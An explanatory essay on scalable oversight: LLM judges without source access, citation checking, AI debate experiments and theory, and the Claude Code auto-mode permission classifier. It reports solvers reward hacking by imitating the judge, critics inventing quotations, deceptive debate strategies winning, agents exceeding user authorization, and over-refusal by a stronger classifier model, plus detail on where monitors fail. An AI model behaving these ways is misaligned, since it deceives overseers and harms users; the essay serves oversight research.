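Recall makes this result look more impressive than it is, because a judge can find most errors by objecting to nearly everything. Even with the relevant 11% of the source removed, the judge's recall was 87%. False alarms are more informative than recall. The judge raised 3.36 per error-free answer with the full source and 3.73 with only the relevant 11%, a small rise but enough to miss the target set beforehand. When the relevant sentences were missing, the number nearly tripled. These figures are rough, since only 33 of the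 answers were free of errors and another language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error.

Extra material can also make a judge worse. For one set of news summaries, the researchers had a correct reference summary of each article, written by a person. They gave the judge the article, the reference summary, both or neither.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
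|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | About 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

When the judge had both the article and a reference summary, it flagged more than twice as many correct sentences as when it had the article alone, even though it still had all the information it needed to reach the same verdicts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge mostly compared the two short summaries because that was easier than searching the article. A good summary can include a fact that the reference leaves out, and the judge then treats this fact as unsupported.

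On questions with a single correct answer, having that answer helped the judge, which scored 0.919 with the answer alone and 0.852 with the source text. Similarly, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that agreement among AI graders of Thai bar-exam essays fell from 0.77 to 0.47 without the model answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence, because graders can agree and all be wrong.

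### Revising an answer on a blind judge's advice

A blind judge can do more damage when an AI acts on the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues gave two models instructions that included requirements a program could check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A blind judge criticized the responses, the models revised them, and the program checked them again. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. It instead rose to 87% when the models were only told to revise, 88% when they received an informed judge's complaints, and 90% when they received the program's own list of unmet requirements.

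After receiving the blind judge's complaints, the models met 90 requirements they had previously missed but failed 331 they had previously met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had objected to something that already met the requirement. In a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell over successive rounds of revision, from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

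This judge saw none of the instructions, which is an extreme case. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as might happen if a company put the requirements in separate instructions to its AI. The share still fell by 8 percentage points. On other tasks, the blind judge's feedback wasn't clearly worse than no feedback. The share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 77% to 73% with the blind judge's feedback, and to 74% when the model was only told to revise. On arithmetic, the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 85% with the feedback, and to 69% when the model was only told to revise.

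### Why citations reduce what the judge has to read

A citation points the judge to the relevant part of the source. Suppose the assistant had written that a second floor costs $100 to $300 per square foot and cited the sentence with those figures. If the specification is that the cited passage must support the claim, the judge could reach the correct verdict by comparing the two, without seeing anything else the assistant had read.

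The judge should fetch the passage from the original document, since an agent could misquote it or make it up. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a checker on this principle for AI personal assistants. In one example, an assistant replied "Done—report updated" after a job with 51 recorded steps. The checker looked up the user's Amazon spending, which was $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data. A separate step retrieved each figure from its stated location before the checker could use it, and the verdict came with a list of its evidence.

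The team tested the checker on 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of complaints that are correct, where 1 is perfect. A judge that read only the assistant's reply scored at most 0.70 with each of eight underlying models. But access to the evidence wasn't enough by itself, since another checker that could inspect both the saved files and the record of the assistant's actions scored only 0.52.

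A genuine quotation can still mislead. If it lists prices, the next sentence in the source might say that they date from 1995, and a judge that sees only what the agent selected wouldn't know. Kumar and colleagues chose the sentences closest to each claim, but an agent that chooses its own evidence may leave out whatever counts against its claim. One possible remedy is to let opposing AIs choose the quotations.

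### Claims that something is absent

The assistant's reply about the second floor was a claim of absence, since it implied that none of the three passages gave the cost. One sentence was enough to refute it. If it had been true, no quotation could have proved it, and the judge would have had to read all three passages. A judge can't confirm that a fact is missing from a collection until it has read every document, because any unread one might contain the fact.

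The judge also has to know that it has the whole collection. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A list of titles without this phrase justifies the answer "no" if it is the official index of the whole conference, but only "unknown" if it contains just the top 20 search results or the main track. The paper tested three fairly small models. Given plain instructions, they answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown".

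Software often hides that a list is incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". Three AI judges that saw this output all accepted the false claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents from that year. When the output began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", all three rejected the claim. Another tool reported "Searched the FULL text" after reading only the first million characters of a document.

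Jeffries also checked whether the judges had misunderstood their job. He gave them 46 false answers that agents had written after reading misleading output of this kind. The judges accepted 96% when he asked whether the output supported the answer and 98% when he asked whether the answer was correct. When he also gave them the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct, they accepted none. They had missed the errors because they lacked those facts.

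A gap in a record can lead a judge to ignore better evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to find answers citing internet standards that newer ones had already replaced. Given summaries of the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such citations. When the researchers added a record of replacements that omitted these 24 and listed the old standards as still in force, Gemini caught only 1. Changing those entries to "no replacement recorded", which was true, raised this to 6. A warning that the record was incomplete raised it to 22, but also brought back false alarms about standards that were still in force. The other three judges tested also caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than without it.

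An agent can make a claim of absence easier to check by narrowing it. For example, it can claim that it searched three named folders and found no report on an incident, instead of claiming that nobody wrote one. The overseer can confirm the searches from a log that the agent can't alter. *GroundEval* (2026) tests agents in a similar way and counts a correct "no" only if the agent looked in the expected places. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) goes further and requires a separate negative finding for every page of a record. Even these checks can't rule out an event that nobody recorded.

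An overseer could also reread a random sample of the pages, but this works only if the supposedly missing fact appears on many pages. If it appeared on just one page out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including that page.

### Answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm

Some research questions list conditions that the right answer has to meet. One question in BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, asks for a video game released in 1992. Its other conditions include that the first game in the series appeared in a famous record book and that the fifth was the first with Chinese dubbing. Finding the game could mean looking through many series, but anyone who has a candidate can look up each condition.

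*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference by counting how often three models used a search tool. Its per-question averages include GAIA, a benchmark that needs less searching.

| Model | BrowseComp: find an answer | BrowseComp: check an answer | GAIA: find an answer | GAIA: check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
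| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Checking an answer took far fewer searches than finding one on BrowseComp, but on GAIA, K2 needed nearly the same number for both. The difference therefore depends on how hard the answer is to find.

These counts measure effort, not whether the checks were right, but checking did improve the final answers. On BrowseComp, the most common answer from eight attempts by GLM-4.5 was correct 35.7% of the time. Further attempts using about 560 more searches per question raised this to 40.8%, while checking the existing answers with about 100 searches raised it to 45%. The test used a sample of only 100 questions, so the gap between 40.8% and 45% is about four questions.

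The checker had the same access to the web as the model that found the answer, so it could fetch the missing facts itself. It also helps to check one condition at a time. In experiments with a different research agent, *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) found that a checker that had no small, targeted questions to answer tended to solve the whole task again, so it could make the same mistakes as the agent.

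Confirming that an answer meets every condition doesn't show that no other answer does. In an example from *Argus* (2026), two sources supported a research system's first answer to a question about a graduate student, but the system changed its answer after searching for other students who fitted the description. Question writers can reduce this problem by discarding any question for which an agent finds a second plausible answer, as in the process described in *REDSearcher* (2026).

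### How often citations support their claims

AI research reports usually contain many citations, but a citation helps an overseer only if the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested reports by 14 models. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims they were cited for. An overseer who opened each link and read only the headline would miss most of the citations that didn't support their claims.

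More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble keeping track of so many sources.

The true rates may be higher. A language model decided whether each page supported its claim, and the team reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments. If a passage had a single citation at the end, the test applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. Other tests have given different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which 78% to 94% of citations were accurate and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Newer models may also do better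 than the ones in these tests.

Some citations are bad because the writer saw too little of the source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) studied a small research agent that runs on a personal device. When the agent saw more of each source's text, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims, up from 45%.

A claim with a bad citation can still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of chatbots' claims had support from a page cited elsewhere in the reply, or from a search result the reply didn't cite. A judge that reads only the adjacent citation will reject these claims. The judge can then ask the agent for the right page, which should take little effort to provide if the agent has already found it.

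## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In a debate, two AIs that have read the same material defend opposite answers, so each can cite what the other leaves out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs this way so that people could judge answers they couldn't work out themselves. The proposal assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

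In most experiments on hidden information, two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and receive a question about it with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each defends a different answer. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal from the story. Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. The story is fiction, so general knowledge is of little use to the judge.

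Researchers usually compare debate with a setup in which a single adviser, who has also read the story, defends an answer picked by a coin flip. The judge knows that the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time.

### One quotation, with and without a rival

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes transcripts of debates in which people played every role. One question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

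The debater with the wrong answer quoted what Pashkov says to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine and seems decisive. After one round, the judge gave the correct answer only a 30% chance. In the third round, the debater with the correct answer quoted a later scene in which Pashkov takes an invoice stolen from the Cubans and plants it in a stolen car, and another in which an officer reports the discovery. The judge noticed that all this happens after the sale and that the first debater hadn't contested any of it, and gave the correct answer a 99% chance.

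A second judge faced the same question with only an adviser, who defended the wrong answer using the same line. The judge questioned the adviser for eleven rounds, asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer, and requested the first and last 500 characters of the story. The adviser mentioned the Cubans' arrest and the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never the scene where he plants it. The judge suspected that the adviser was hiding something but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

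The adviser's quotation fits a story in which Pashkov frames the Cubans and also one in which he doesn't. The judge can't tell which story is the real one by verifying the quotation, because it would be genuine in either. A rival who has read the story knows which other passage would show the difference, and wins by showing it to the judge.

### Results when the story is hidden

The earliest experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer each question. Workers were more accurate when they saw quotations chosen by people who had read the story, but adding a written argument for each answer didn't help further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments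 and allowed five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% with the arguments as well, a difference small enough to be chance. In both experiments, though, the judges could also search the story, so the arguments could save them time but couldn't give them facts that were otherwise out of reach.

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and recruited better debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used AI debaters, with both people and AI models as judges.

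| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered roughly 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. Debates between humans led to 84% accuracy while revealing an average of 3.5% of the story. Single advisers revealed 5.8% and did worse, so the choice of passages mattered more than the amount.

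Debate had no advantage in the second row, probably because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill directly by having each AI write up to 32 versions of an argument and keep the most persuasive. As the AIs became more persuasive, judges grew more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. If that pattern holds for more capable models, the case for adding a rival adviser will strengthen.

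Judges also made different mistakes with a human adviser than in human debates. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with an adviser, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence, and a more skillful adviser would hide it even better. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence, and in about a third the judge had stopped too early. Better debaters could reduce the first problem, and requiring one more round could reduce the second.

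### Why the quotations matter

When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation system, AI judges became less accurate. The judges were more accurate with only the quotations than with both quotations and arguments, because free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find a bare list of quotations unnatural to read.

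Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, leaving the judge with two consistent stories and no way to choose between them. The judge therefore needs evidence that neither debater can forge, in addition to hearing both sides. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data for physics. They also found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions to ignore them, so deleting these in software would be safer than labeling them.

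A single adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate, since most AI assistants are right more often. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the AIs choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

### Judges who lack ability instead

The same experiments covered tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge had the whole question but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't read, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters differed only in ability. A judge who can see everything may learn little from a debate and can still be misled by a bad argument.

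*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding a text from judges does not reduce their ability to reason, so the story experiments represent only part of the future gap between people and AI. The experiments apply to an overseer who is capable enough but hasn't read what the agent read.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair of claims was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Its advantage over the judges was in ability, since it knew more about the subjects and was presumably better at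 arguing about them, but it had no secret document.

Judges chose a claim before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, partly because the 507 people were divided among five arrangements and only some of them took part in this one. The debate group also started below 50%, so judges could have gained almost 9 of the 16 points by replacing their first choice with a coin flip. The best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, came from combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence.

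AI judges mostly didn't improve. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models had less room to improve than people did because they started at 84% or more, but that can't explain the declines.

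Debate may also help people who are already right avoid being misled. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, 8.6% of the debates turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of the sessions with a single adviser.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

All these experiments used debate to reach a verdict. The original proposal was to use the verdicts as rewards in training, which gives the AIs a much stronger incentive to find the judge's weaknesses.

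Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answers were correct. The judge saw only the solution in one setup, while in the other a second copy of the solver criticized the solution first. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

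Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the last two. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

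The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without a restriction of this kind, debate training will probably teach AIs to manipulate the judge. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it received more reward for attacking them.

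When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. The judge could see the solution, so it failed for lack of ability or effort, not information. The automatic check from the story experiments would have caught the invented quotations with almost no effort. Letting the solver reply to the criticism made the weak judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe parallel work by Wells and others in which training raised the solver's accuracy but the critic's spurious objections got worse.

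Debates about hidden stories provide similar evidence. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and evolved its instructions, keeping those that won the most debates. They evolved seven families of strategies separately, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. Rational argument led for most of one 20-generation run, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. In another run, the strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. The late rise of deception in the first run suggests that this link might not hold if the instructions were evolved for much longer.

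### How much the judge has to inspect

A judge in these experiments reads the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge needs to read. They define a problem's Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits, or yes-or-no facts, that a judge must inspect to be sure of a correct verdict when the honest debater plays well. The bits can come from the debate or the original material.

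Suppose eight records are each marked "sale" or "refund". Five are refunds, but Alice claims that the number of refunds is even. A judge working alone would have to read all eight records to check her claim, because any single record could change the answer. The rules require Alice to state whether the number of refunds is odd or even in each pair of records, each half and the whole set.

| Records | Refunds | Truth | Alice's entry |
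|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | Odd | Odd |
| 3–4 | 2 | Even | Even |
| 5–6 | 1 | Odd | Even |
| 7–8 | 1 | Odd | Odd |
| 1–4 | 3 | Odd | Odd |
| 5–8 | 2 | Even | Odd |
| 1–8 | 5 | Odd | Even |

To reach a false total, Alice has to make at least one entry that doesn't follow from the two items below it. In this case, it is her entry for records 5–6. Her entry for 5–8 is also false, but it follows correctly from what she wrote for 5–6 and 7–8. Her opponent, Bob, points to the entry for 5–6. The judge opens both records, finds one refund and rejects Alice's claim. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no bad entry to point to.

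Bob needs three bits to name one of the seven entries. The judge also reads Alice's entry and the two records, which makes six bits in total. This hardly improves on reading eight records, but each doubling of the number of records adds only one bit. For 1,048,576 records, the judge reads 23. More generally, if a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

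bits. The judge can't do much better. With k yes-or-no readings, each chosen in light of the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places the judge could ever look. If all n records matter, k therefore has to be at least about log₂(n).

The paper's main result is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. These are roughly the problems a computer could solve with unlimited time, a moderate amount of memory, and a moderate amount of advice prepared in advance for each problem size. Irving and colleagues had already proved that a judge with limited computing power can decide the problems in the closely related class PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate, and the new result shows that the judge can ignore almost all of the debate.

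The judge opens very few records but must be able to open any of them, since Alice would otherwise put her false entry above a record that the judge can't read. In the story experiments, the quotation software provides this access by looking up passages for the judge. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad entry.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

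Real debaters have limited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that its opponent can't refute in any reasonable time. Suppose Alice gives a long argument for a false conclusion, with a mistake in one of its many steps. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, and Alice might not know where it is either. The judge sees a long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, which is also what the judge would see if the conclusion were true.

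Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply in 2025. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely he thinks each one is to be true, instead of having to name the false one. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither of them can locate the mistake, Alice can't easily show that any particular estimate is wrong, so hiding the mistake no longer gives her an advantage.

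This works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences between estimates. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them. If Bob gives each step an independent 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 37% chance. If he gives each step 100%, the conclusion is certain. The outcome then depends on a difference of one percentage point per step, which no human judge could settle. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2025 guarantee therefore covers only problems that debaters can divide in a sufficiently stable way. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions rather than for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

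Li and colleagues offer a simpler protocol for the same problems. Bob can either choose one of Alice's smaller claims to examine or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he objects and is right, Alice loses. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her, and says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 support her, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and a 95% chance by checking ten. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported her, being wrong about one could overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object to that argument instead of checking every paper.

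A paper may be too complicated to judge, so the debaters can divide the claim about it in the same way. With three levels of division, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of finding a false claim that the judge can assess directly. About 190 repetitions raise that chance to 95%, while checking everything could mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, small claims. Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the human judge as a black box that only answers questions.

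The rule against sensitive arguments excludes much valid reasoning. A mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps fails if any one of them is false, so Bob could reject it as too sensitive even if it is correct. Lean accepts such proofs because its kernel checks every step without relying on human judgment. There is no such kernel for arguments about history or economics, so if a long one depended on every step, Alice would have to find independent evidence for her conclusion.

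## A permission check that is not shown what the agent read

A debate takes too long for a coding agent that may need permission for dozens of commands an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped reading them closely. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

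The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tool outputs, which include the files, web pages and search results the agent has read. Anthropic withholds this material on purpose, even though judges of written answers did much worse without the sources.

### Three tiers and two stages

Most actions never reach the classifier.

| Tier | Actions | Check |
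|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and narrow commands the user has allowed in advance | None |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | None, because the user can review these changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, such as most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere | Classifier |

Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

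In the third tier, the classifier's first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage rereads the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

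Leaving the second tier unchecked is risky if the project folder contains more than code. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode 128 ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete branches and stored files. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that the classifier never examined. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of those files, which had the same effect in the test. Overall, 81% of the unsafe actions went through, as did 70% of those the classifier examined. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

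### Why the classifier sees so little

Anthropic's first reason for withholding the agent's explanations is that they could lead the classifier to a wrong verdict. An agent might write that it owns a file whether or not it has checked, just as the refund agent could report a crack in an undamaged kettle.

The second reason is that tool outputs may contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted by an attacker to hijack the agent, and these can't mislead a classifier that never reads them. The agent still reads them, so a separate program scans tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious ones. (Other designs keep planted text away from the part of the agent that plans.) Anthropic adds that the classifier rarely needs the outputs. For example, sending private data to an unknown website without the user's permission is unacceptable whatever the agent read beforehand.

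When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a set of real actions that had gone too far. It lacked the skill to ignore the extra material. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the classifier. But the test added the messages and the outputs together, so it doesn't establish that the outputs alone would worsen the classifier's performance.

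A version of the check that was shown only the agent's commands let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the user's messages, an agent that deletes a branch on request looks the same as one that deletes it on its own initiative.

### The first results

Anthropic measured both kinds of error, using different actions for each.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
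|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Acceptable action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. For every 10,000 acceptable actions, the first stage would stop about 850, and the second would release all but 40. The second stage reasons for longer but gets no new information. It can't block anything the first stage passed, so it can only increase the share of dangerous actions that go through.

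The false positive rate is fairly precise, but the 17% false negative rate is based on only nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

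### Why most misses concerned consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, even though the request doesn't mention one. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

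The command alone often shows whether an action is dangerous. A force-push, for example, overwrites history no matter who asks for it. Whether the user consented to the action depends on what they meant, and their messages are only partial evidence of that. Two users might both type "clean up my old branches", one meaning only the branches on her computer and the other also meaning those on the team's server. Tool outputs wouldn't help distinguish the two requests, because neither user's intention is recorded in any file.

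Anthropic's instructions to the classifier avoid this problem by counting an action as authorized only if the user's messages authorize it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized. The correct verdict then depends on messages the classifier can read, not on hidden intentions. The classifier should stop both users' agents before a mass deletion, and the second user has to say more precisely what she wants. Under this rule, mistaking "clean up the PR" for permission to force-push is an error of skill. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by rewording the instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

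Under the current rules, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user who wants to allow a dangerous action must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the ban. But it has to reread the ban in the conversation each time, so it loses the ban if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation.

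In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much unstated rules matter by running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the 128 requests from Ji and colleagues' benchmark. The products' permission checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that were out of scope, meaning they affected something the user wasn't supposed to change. But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files.

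The team then gave each request an extra sentence naming the permitted owner, environment and project, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the rule stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

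The classifier judged the original requests a second time for this comparison, and Claude Code's rate rose from 54% to 67% because it is based on only 24 actions and the classifier's verdicts vary. Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which extra caution alone would not usually achieve.

Stronger models didn't have this effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second-stage review and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the number it blocked rose from 23 to 134.

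Stating the rule also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike the instructions a busy user would write. Their finding suggests that many of the misses in Ji and colleagues' earlier test involved rules that nobody had told the classifier.

### A job the user never named

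In one case from Anthropic's records, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent asked the computing cluster for a list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to cancel it. Suppose the job's identifier was abc123. The classifier sees the request and the command to cancel abc123, but not the list of jobs.

| What happened | What the classifier sees | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The list showed abc123 as the user's only job | "Cancel my job", then a command to cancel abc123 | Allow |
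| The agent guessed from similar names and picked a colleague's job | The same | Block |
| The agent invented the identifier | The same | Block |

The classifier cannot see where the identifier came from. Anthropic accepts this gap to keep planted text away from the classifier. Auto mode is meant to block the command in all three cases. Blocking is wrong only in the first, where the user can solve the problem by naming the job.

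Yang and colleagues' experiments show how much the list would help. They had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure, with and without the tool outputs. The table gives the share of out-of-scope actions of all kinds that the models approved.

| | Commands only | Commands and tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 58% | 62% |
| Request with the rule stated | 9% | 2% |

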